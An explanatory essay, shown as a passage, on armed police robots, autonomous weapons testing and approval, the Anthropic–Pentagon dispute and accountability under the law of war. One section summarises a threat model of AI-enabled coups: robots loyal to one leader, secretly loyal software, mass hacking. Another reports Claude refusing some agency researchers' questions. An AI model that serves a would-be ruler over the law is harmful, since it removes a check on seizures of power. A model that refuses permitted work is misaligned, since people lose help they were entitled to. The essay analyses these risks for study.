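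The police chief said that any other option would have put officers in grave danger. Few doubted that Johnson was dangerous, since he had killed several people and was still armed, but critics questioned whether he was an immediate threat while cornered and whether the robot could have delivered tear gas instead of a bomb. The robot kept officers out of his line of fire, which also gave them more time to wait.

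San Francisco took up the question six years later, because a new California law required police to get approval for their military-style equipment. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases. The police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that officers controlled all its robots remotely and that it had no plans to fit guns to them. A robot might, however, carry an explosive to break into a building or disable a violent suspect. Only three senior officers could authorise this.

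The department said it would normally class such a charge as an intermediate use of force, but would class it higher if the charge killed or seriously injured someone. Nobody can know the result in advance, so this classification is a poor guide to when police should use a charge.

After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December and unanimously banned lethal robots for the time being (Fortune, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots*, 2022). The board left a committee free to bring the idea back. Oakland's police had wanted robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

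### Police drones and the rules in 2026

American police mostly use drones for observation. Oceanside, California, sends them to emergency calls ahead of officers. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that the city's trial halved response times for the most urgent calls. In Sacramento County, a pilot attached a magnet to a drone and used it to pull a knife from the hand of a man hiding in a garage, according to Police1's *From rescues to SWAT standoffs*. A police technology company sponsored the series in which that article appeared, but the case is a good example of police using less force because they had a drone.

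Some companies want to use drones against attackers in schools. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, proposed drones armed with them to stop school shootings, but paused the project after a backlash. *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, by Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes a newer plan by a company called Campus Guardian Angel, which scheduled trials in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. Its drones can crash into an attacker or spray an irritant.

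EFF objects that the public demonstrations used stationary mannequins, and that an attacker who shoots at a drone may hit pupils behind it. The company has yet to prove that the idea works, though a drone already in the building could reach an attacker before the police do.

EFF says the United States has no substantial regulation of when police may use force by drone. A few states, including Maine, Oregon, Virginia and Illinois, have barred police from arming drones, but a law about aircraft may not cover a robot on wheels. North Dakota bans only lethal weapons on police drones, so its ban doesn't cover Tasers or tear gas.

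California's legislature unanimously passed a bill in 2024 to ban armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote in his veto message, quoted in POLICE Magazine, that police sometimes use remotely operated robots with less-lethal force against armed suspects who have barricaded themselves in. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), a later attempt at a ban, failed on 2 February 2026. The rule that led to San Francisco's vote remains in force. It requires police to get their local government's approval to acquire or use weaponised vehicles and aircraft, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee.

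Massachusetts came closest to a broad law. Its House voted 155 to 1 for a bill that would ban arming robots or using them to threaten or restrain people. Mintz reports that under the bill, police could still use robots for bomb disposal or against an imminent threat, would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and would have to publish regular reports. In July 2026 the bill was still before a Senate committee.

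One New York bill would ban armed police robots and unarmed ones that might injure people. It has been in committee since January, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). Another New York proposal would ban civilians from arming robots but exempt the police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) advised lawmakers on what a ban should contain in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*.

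Rules elsewhere vary just as much. Bavaria's police law forbids armed drones outright. Police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in February 2024.

### When police may kill

An army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, even when they are asleep, but police may not attack anyone on that basis. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) let officers fire at people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if milder means won't work. They may intentionally kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless this would be pointless or put someone at serious risk.

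American constitutional law is looser. It requires an officer's force to be reasonable in the circumstances, but not always to be the last resort. Police still can't shoot someone just for running away, and they are expected to give a warning where feasible.

Police who kill often say that they feared for their own lives. A robot has no life to protect, and its operator may be in another building, so lethal force would have to be justified by the need to protect somebody else. Police also nearly always work among people they are supposed to protect, whereas an army can clear an area of civilians before it sends in a weapon. Those people include the suspect, whom police should arrest alive if they can.

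### A man with a phone

Suppose a police robot finds a man in a dark car park with a small object in his hand. The robot orders him to drop it, and he doesn't move.

An armed robot must first work out what a person is holding. In March 2018 two officers in Sacramento shot dead Stephon Clark in his grandmother's garden because they mistook his phone for a gun. A helicopter with a thermal camera had guided them to him, but its images did not show what was in his hand.

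If a man doesn't obey a robot's order, the robot must work out why. He may be deaf, drunk, frightened, wearing headphones or unable to understand the language. In September 2017 an officer in Oklahoma City shot dead Magdiel Sanchez, a deaf man holding a metal pipe, while neighbours shouted that he couldn't hear. A robot might record such shouts, but it would also have to determine that they were about this man and probably true.

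Even if the object is a gun, the man may be carrying it legally, or may intend to harm only himself. The robot would have to judge whether he is about to use it, whether anyone is in danger, whether milder force would be enough, and who might be hit if a shot missed. It would have to reassess all of this whenever he moved. A robot that usually makes each judgement correctly could still be unreliable over a whole encounter. If an encounter called for six judgements, and the robot made each correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would get all six right in only about 74 per cent of encounters, assuming independent errors, though many of the mistakes would not lead to a shooting.

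As in war, the best argument for sending a robot is that it can wait where a frightened person might shoot. It can repeat an order in another language, shine a light on an unidentified object, or let a suspect shoot it. If nobody else is nearby, there is no reason for it to use lethal force. An unarmed robot can do all of this too, so the argument supports using robots in policing more than it supports arming them.

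### From a camera to a robot

Several of the parts needed to connect a camera to an armed robot already exist. St. Petersburg, Florida, has 14 police drones that work with a central intelligence room, according to Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026). In New Orleans, a private camera network used live face recognition to send alerts to officers' phones until the police paused the alerts in 2025. Other software searches video for guns. No police force is publicly known to let such an alert automatically dispatch an armed robot.

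Face recognition has already led police to arrest the wrong people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition had matched a blurred picture of a shoplifter to his old driving licence photograph. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a similar false match. The victim had picked her from a set of photographs, but police had included hers because of the software's match, so the victim's choice was weak confirmation. After Williams sued, Detroit agreed to stop making arrests based only on face recognition.

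Errors in other kinds of identification are just as dangerous. In August 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on a woman and four children and made them lie face down in a car park. A plate reader had flagged their car as stolen, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. Comparing the record with the vehicle would have revealed the mistake.

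In October 2025, gun-detection software at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps in a pupil's hand for a gun. School security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and reported it, so the school's officer called the police. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the pupil, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and searched him. They found no weapon and let him go.

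If an armed robot had responded to the same false alarm, the outcome would have depended on how much the robot or its operator relied on the alert. The officers could at least discover the error by talking to Allen and searching him. A robot that received only the label "armed suspect" might treat a frightened boy's movement as confirmation. Face recognition also has the base-rate problem, because few people in any crowd are wanted.

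A correct match also isn't a reason to use force. It may show that someone is wanted for theft, but not that he is threatening anyone now. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except in certain serious cases.

### Enforcers that never refuse

All these errors involve police who are trying to find the right person. A different worry is that armed robots would obey a ruler who wants to use them against peaceful people.

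Governments that order violence against crowds need people to carry it out, and those people sometimes refuse. In Manila in 1986, marines in armoured vehicles did not fire on the crowds that blocked their way, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left the country the next day.

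Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If robots fully replaced soldiers, and their software put one leader's orders above the law, that leader could seize power with almost no human support. The robots wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

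The paper describes other ways to reach the same result. A developer could secretly make the software loyal to himself, or someone could hack many robots at once through a shared flaw. According to the paper, armies are likely to be cautious, but a war or an arms race could make them hurry. All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and a robot like the Phantom MK1 is nowhere near replacing a soldier.

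A ruler who is already in power might need much less, because remote control also reduces the number of people who have to agree. Suppose each person ordered to fire has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. Among 1,000 soldiers, about 200 would refuse. If five operators controlled all the weapons, there would be a 33 per cent chance that none would refuse. In reality, refusals spread from one soldier to the next, but they may spread less easily among a few operators whom the ruler has picked for loyalty and who can't hear the crowd.

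One reply is that robots depend on people too, because somebody has to charge, repair and load them, and technicians can go on strike. The Ukrainian robot that held its position for 45 days still needed servicing about every two days. Robots also depend on communications. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its drones knocked out remote-controlled guns and communications towers along the border. This is a good reply for the robots of 2026, but it would no longer hold if AI could also do physical work, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect it eventually will. Even before then, a technician in a depot may find it easier to go along with a massacre than a soldier who has to look at the people he is shooting.

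Sceptics also point out that cruel governments have rarely lacked men willing to carry out their orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and sent others, who killed hundreds of people at least. Soldiers' refusal is therefore an unreliable check. But a government that can't be sure its soldiers will obey may hesitate to give the order, and such cases are hard to count.

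Obedience can also save lives if the order is to hold fire. On 30 January 1972 British paratroopers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Londonderry, and a fourteenth died later. A public inquiry found that none of the dead or wounded had posed a threat that justified the shooting, and that soldiers had lost their self-control. Robots under a restrained commander might not have fired. They would make police more predictable under a tyrant as well as under a decent government.

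Robots could in principle refuse illegal orders as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest training military AI to do so, and possibly forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens. They admit that it is hard to say what such a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. A leader might also order engineers to remove the restrictions. They therefore also suggest dividing command, so that no single person controls enough robots to seize power and large groups of robots act only if several officials approve.

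## Testing, approval and limits on use

An army that wants its robots to refuse illegal orders, or its drones to avoid attacking tractors, needs evidence that they will. The obvious method is to test the weapon many times and count the mistakes. This works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones, which will still occur when an army launches thousands of drones.

### What a clean test record proves

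If a weapon attacks something it shouldn't on a fraction *p* of its missions, and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 1,000 test missions in a row without a wrong attack is 37 per cent, so such a run is weak evidence that the rate is lower. The chance of 3,000 in a row is only 5 per cent.

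Statisticians use the same formula to set an upper bound on the failure rate. They find the rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no failures just 5 per cent of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | about 10% |
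| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials can't show that. A single wrong attack in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and the testers would then need roughly 1,750 more trials without a wrong attack to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. At ten trials a day, the first 3,000 take most of a year. Ukraine has reportedly launched 10,000 Hornet drones, and even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten wrong attacks over that many launches.

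The trials also have to be independent. If testers fly 100 times at each of 30 sites, and the software makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular barn, the 3,000 flights are closer to 30 independent trials. The bound is then about 10 per cent.

Supporters of autonomy can fairly object that no army tests its pilots like this, and that waiting for 3,000 trials may keep a safer weapon out of use. The number of trials should depend on how often human crews make the same mistakes. If crews wrongly attacked on 2 per cent of missions, about 150 trials without a wrong attack would be enough to suggest that the machine did better. But nobody has a reliable figure for the human error rate.

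### Why the bound lapses

A bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is about 10 per cent, and an army that begins a winter campaign has to use that figure. The same problem arises when the army moves the weapon from open steppe to a region with different farm vehicles.

Enemy tactics are harder to test for than weather, because an enemy who finds a disguise or decoy that works will use it everywhere. The failure rate can then jump within days, and testers could not have predicted the jump from a random sample of last month's conditions.

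Each software update also makes the weapon partly new for statistical purposes. Engineers can argue that most of the code is unchanged and repeat only the tests relevant to the change. This is sensible for ordinary code but riskier for a detector, because retraining it on one kind of object can change its scores for others. An army that retrained its detectors every week would need nearly 430 trials a day to re-establish the 1 in 1,000 bound each time.

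Simulators and piloted drones can provide evidence at lower cost. Simulators can run a million missions overnight, but any limit they establish on the error rate applies only to the simulated world. Engineers can also run the targeting software on piloted drones, without letting it control anything, and record what it would have attacked. This provides many trials in real conditions, including on ordinary streets, and is probably the best way to find a rare fault before it kills someone. It still can't test the software in conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as next winter's weather or a new enemy tactic.

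### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers most of these difficulties but sets no numerical thresholds. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of the system interact. After software changes, they must check that the critical safety features still work, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for new conditions that call for more tests.

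The directive tells the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it specifies no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a missile defence at sea and a drone over a town need different standards. But without fixed values, two officials can read the same test report and disagree about whether the weapon passed.

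Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

In the first review, reviewers check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement, accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they examine the completed tests, the operators' training, the full legal review and the arrangements for monitoring. The tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

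An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. The rule is well designed, because much the same changes undermine a test result. Its weakness is that a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them being substantial enough to require a review.

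Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, so a drone with last-mile autonomy doesn't need them. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that target objects to defend crewed sites, crewed vehicles or uncrewed craft. Autonomous weapons are exempt too if they use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects. All of these weapons still need testing and legal review.

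In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules, and it sets no time limit on waivers. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has publicly disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the reviews have blocked a weapon.

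### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No reliable public report shows that the Pentagon had issued the update by the end of November, so it isn't known what would change.

The memorandum could support either a looser or a stricter directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego, concerned about the push for speed, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident to get a host country to restrict American bases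 or flights. This is a good practical argument for careful testing because it applies even to readers who care only about American military power.

Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon is short of people to do the checking. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the military's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Such monitoring is how an army would learn that its old test results no longer hold. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey doesn't show that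 anyone broke the directive.

Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that units must accept relevant test results from other parts of the government, that officials should issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and that legal reviews should take no more than ten days. Sharing results is a good idea, because 1,000 trials by each of three services can add up to 3,000 if all three tested the same version in the conditions where the next unit will use it. The memo covers only counter-drone weapons, whose targets are usually uncrewed, though a missed shot or a falling drone can still kill someone below.

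### Limits and stop controls

Commanders can also accept that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes, and restrict what it can do when it does. The main limits, many of which states have also proposed as international rules, work like this:

| Limit | What it helps prevent | What it leaves | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted target types | Attacks on objects the software recognises as something else | A tractor that the software labels as a tank | Still works |
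| Area | Attacks far from the place the commander studied | Wrong identifications inside the area | Works while the drone knows its position |
| Duration | Attacks based on old information | Changes within the permitted time | Still works |
| Number of attacks | Many repetitions of one fault | The first wrong attack | Drones can count their own attacks but perhaps not the group's |
| No civilians present | Deaths of bystanders | People nobody saw, or who arrive later | Nobody can warn the drone of a change |
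| Abort command | Attacks that someone sees are wrong | Errors that people miss or notice too late | Fails |
| Self-deactivation | Late attacks and live explosives on the ground | Errors before it switches off | Works if it needs no signal |
| Secure log | Repetition of an error on later missions | The error it records | Survives only if someone recovers it |

The most important design choice is what the drone does when it loses contact. Designers can make it attack only while it keeps receiving permission, so that it calls off the attack if the operator does nothing or the signal is lost. But an enemy can then stop it with a jammer, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons.

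Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended time, area and other limits must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, so a drone that stays within those limits can continue without contact and still comply.

A log does little for the people in the target area that day, but without one the army may repeat a mistaken strike. The unit that launches the drone can keep a sealed copy of its settings, including the software version, the permitted targets, the confidence threshold and the boundary of the target area, in case the explosion destroys the drone's own recorder. Investigators could then at least tell a bad order from a software failure.

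### One mission near a village

Suppose a scout sees ten armoured vehicles in a wood two kilometres from a village. The commander has six autonomous drones whose detector finds 80 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian ones. If the drones also searched the village and assessed 100 civilian vehicles once each, the chance of at least one wrong mark would be 87 per cent, assuming independent errors. The commander instead limits the search to an area around the wood, whose boundary is one kilometre from the nearest house. Five civilian vehicles might pass through that area, which would reduce the chance to about 10 per cent because the same detector would assess fewer civilian vehicles.

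If the enemy is jamming satellite signals, the drones may miscalculate their position. The commander can allow for this by moving the boundary back, which leaves part of the wood unsearched, or by setting the drones to break off when their position becomes too uncertain.

She also allows twenty minutes for the attack. That period should start when the scout last saw the area, because if the drone takes fifteen minutes to arrive, its information is already at least fifteen minutes old. Even twenty minutes is long for this place, since a tractor at 20 kilometres an hour covers the kilometre from the village to the boundary in three minutes.

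Suppose the enemy jams the link after eight minutes, and a farmer then drives towards the wood with two people in his trailer. The scout sees them and calls for an abort, but the drones can't receive it. The order to attack only armoured vehicles protects the family only if the software labels the tractor correctly. The condition that no civilians may be present was met at launch but no longer is. The six drones may no longer be able to tell one another which have already struck, so if the commander wanted no more than four attacks, she should have launched only four drones. None of these limits helps a tank crew who have climbed out with their hands up, unless the drones can also recognise surrender.

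If the drones had needed continuing permission, they would have turned away when the jamming began, sparing both the family and the enemy's vehicles. Requiring continuing permission is usually better near a village, and a piloted drone with last-mile autonomy or a fibre-optic cable may be better still. But if the vehicles were about to shell the village, turning away could also lead to civilian deaths. The case for letting the drones continue is much stronger in an empty desert, where a family is unlikely to arrive.

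### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armies and governments have set the limits so far, but in February 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, also tried to set limits by refusing to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes" and held that a private company could not decide what those were, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

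Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, though he accepted that such weapons might one day matter for defence. Test statistics support his claim about reliability. A general-purpose model can meet a huge variety of situations, and suppliers replace their models every few months, so a long record without failures is hard to build for any one version and is soon out of date. But Anthropic's refusal would not have kept autonomous drones off the battlefield, because the drones in Ukraine rely on small detectors and don't need a model like Claude.

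The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse to help in the middle of an operation and cost lives. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into a general policy, requiring the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Supporters of the Pentagon's position also argue that voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not a company's board, and that a country whose suppliers could veto its operations would not fully control its own defence. This is convincing against a company that might switch off a system during a war, but less so against one that states its terms before signing, since the government can buy from another supplier. "All lawful purposes" is also a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban fully autonomous ones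 as such, and the main restraint on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or partly waive.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This barred the company's products from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that it was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

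Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered the Pentagon's concern about Anthropic reasonable because Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and because Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

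That reasoning could discourage suppliers from training military AI to refuse illegal orders, a safeguard that some researchers recommend. Such training would build in a form of the behaviour that worried the Pentagon. The government itself could still ask for it, and would then know what the model was meant to refuse.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.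 No decision had been reported by 20 November. The California ruling still stands, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the other law, and it told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

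## Law, responsibility and the treaty talks

The phrase "all lawful purposes" can cover autonomous weapons partly because no treaty deals with them specifically. The general law of war still applies to them. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that Russia and Ukraine have both joined. The United States and Israel have not joined, but they accept that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them.

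### Attacking a target nobody has seen

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct each attack at a specific military objective. A commander who sends drones to attack any armoured vehicle in a wood chooses the type of target and the area, but the software selects the individual vehicle. Supporters of autonomy compare this to a submarine crew firing a homing torpedo at a convoy without knowing which ship it will hit. The comparison holds when everything the weapon can reach and is likely to identify as a target is lawful to attack, as with a group of warships. On a road that farmers also use, the commander depends on the detector to distinguish armoured vehicles from farm vehicles, so she needs good evidence that it can.

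The same weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The law does ban some weapons everywhere, including those that cannot be aimed at a military objective and those whose effects cannot be limited. Few drones fall under these bans, so most of the legal argument is about where and how armies use them.

Proportionality is harder to apply, because the commander must estimate civilian harm before launch, when she doesn't know who will be near the target. In the earlier example of the wood near a village, five civilian vehicles in the search area created about a 10 per cent chance of a wrong attack. If each vehicle carried three people and a wrong attack killed all three, the expected harm would be about 0.3 deaths per mission. Many commanders would accept that to destroy ten armoured vehicles. An army that flew 100 such missions would expect to kill about 30 civilians, yet each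 mission might pass the test, because the law applies the test to each attack separately.

Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and canceling an attack if they learn that the target is civilian. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has lost its link. Artillery shells are legal even though they can't be recalled either, but a shell lands within a minute or two where the gunner aimed it, while a drone may search for half an hour. A commander who sent a drone without a reliable link when one with a reliable link was available might have broken the duty to choose the less dangerous means.

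Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody would have to assess each one, and nobody is in a position to do so. It makes more sense to treat the launch as the attack. The commander must then consider everything the weapon might hit during its flight, which gives her a reason to limit the area it covers and how long it flies.

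A commander doesn't have to foresee the exact target, but she should know what the software treats as a target, what else in the area looks similar, how often the software errs in those conditions, and what the drone does if its link fails. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available, not how the attack turned out. As The Cove points out, an officer may have to meet this standard with software they didn't build or review and can't fully audit. If nobody has measured how often a detector mistakes tractors for tanks, a commander has no basis for expecting little harm on a farm road, and the safer reading of the law is that she shouldn't launch.

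### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

Some of this information should come from a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. To review an autonomous weapon, lawyers need its error rates as well as a description of its design. But each state reviews its own weapons, only a minority of states are known to do so regularly, and they rarely publish the results.

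The Cove reports that academic lawyers also disagree about whether the duty requires a new review when developers update, retrain or replace the model behind software that only advises on targets. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 promises a review when the armed forces acquire a system, and The Cove proposes another when the model later changes. This would be sensible for onboard detectors as well, since retraining can change what the weapon attacks. An army that retrains its models every week can't hold a full review each time, but its lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance and require a new review for any change outside it.

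### Who answers for three deaths

Suppose one of the drones sent to the wood mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the farmer and his two passengers.

The operator who launched the weapon is probably not guilty of a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker intends to attack them. The operator intended to attack armoured vehicles and didn't know the tractor was there. The case against him would be much stronger if he had drawn the search area around the village in order to hit farmers, or had known that the detector marked nearly every tractor as a target.

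The law is less clear if he knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted such recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC's statute generally requires more, so the verdict might depend on which court tries him.

A prosecutor could charge the commander for her own order, but would face the same difficulty over intent. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and didn't try to prevent or punish. The doctrine may not apply here, because the operator may not have committed a crime, and the drone is not a subordinate and can't commit one. A court martial could still convict the commander of neglecting her duty, for example if she never read the test report. That charge doesn't require intent, but her own army would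 have to bring it.

The programmer may have written the detector years earlier for a different region. He could be an accomplice if he knowingly helped somebody to attack civilians, but a careless choice of training images is at most negligence, which isn't a war crime. The ICC tries only individuals, so it can't prosecute the company he works for. The farmer's family could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. In the United States, however, a supplier can often avoid liability if it followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

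The state has the broadest responsibility. It answers for everything its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. If the attack broke the law of war, the state may owe compensation. But it can argue that the mistake was reasonable and therefore broke no rule, and it is usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. In 1996, nearly eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' relatives $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

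The Zaporizhzhia strike is simpler in one respect because, if the investigators are right, people chose to hit a petrol station in an inhabited city, and a prosecutor wouldn't need to explain a machine's mistake. The ICC can try crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. The prosecutor would still have to identify the attackers, get them to The Hague, and show that they knew the station was civilian or expected clearly excessive harm. These are the usual obstacles to a war crimes trial and have little to do with autonomy.

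### The accountability gap

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. He started from the principle that an army can fight justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. A programmer who warned of the machine's limits can't fairly be blamed for choices it later makes by itself, and neither can a commander who couldn't predict or control those choices. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

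Sparrow was writing about machines that learn and act for their own reasons. A drone with a list of objects to attack is much less independent, and its mistakes are closer to equipment faults than to disobedience. The person who loads the list, sets the threshold and picks the area makes most of the important choices. Sparrow's argument is therefore weaker against today's drones than against the weapons he imagined.

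Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. It argued that operators would usually lack criminal intent, that command responsibility doesn't fit a machine, and that immunity and cost would defeat most lawsuits. This argument applies even if the machine has no reasons of its own, as long as its users didn't specifically intend its attacks.

In 2013, responding to an earlier report by the same organisation, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued that a human has decided to use the weapon even when no human controls a particular strike. A commander who sends a weapon that can't tell tractors from tanks into farmland is responsible for the result, just as if she had shelled the fields blindly. His argument is convincing for reckless decisions, which probably include many of the worst cases, but it doesn't cover a case in which everyone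 acted reasonably and the drone still killed the farmer.

Defenders of autonomy say that such cases are accidents, like a missile with a broken fin hitting a farm, and that the law has never required a culprit for every civilian death. The comparison is fair for a single failure, but autonomy also divides the knowledge that would make somebody guilty. The developers may know that the detector confuses tractors with tanks but not that anyone will use it near a village, while the commander who uses it there doesn't know about the confusion. An army can largely fix this by requiring developers to report known errors and commanders to read the reports, so that ignorance becomes a breach of duty.

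The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in a 2016 article, *War Torts*, that states should pay for serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime. This would help the farmer's family more than a failed prosecution. Compensation wouldn't satisfy someone who believes, as Sparrow does, that an individual must bear the blame, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

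### The objection to letting a machine decide

Another objection would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should come from a person who can understand the value of a life. A machine that kills a man because he matches a pattern treats him as an object, whether or not he is a lawful target. In November 2026, the ICRC repeated that "life-and-death decisions" must never be handed to machines, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

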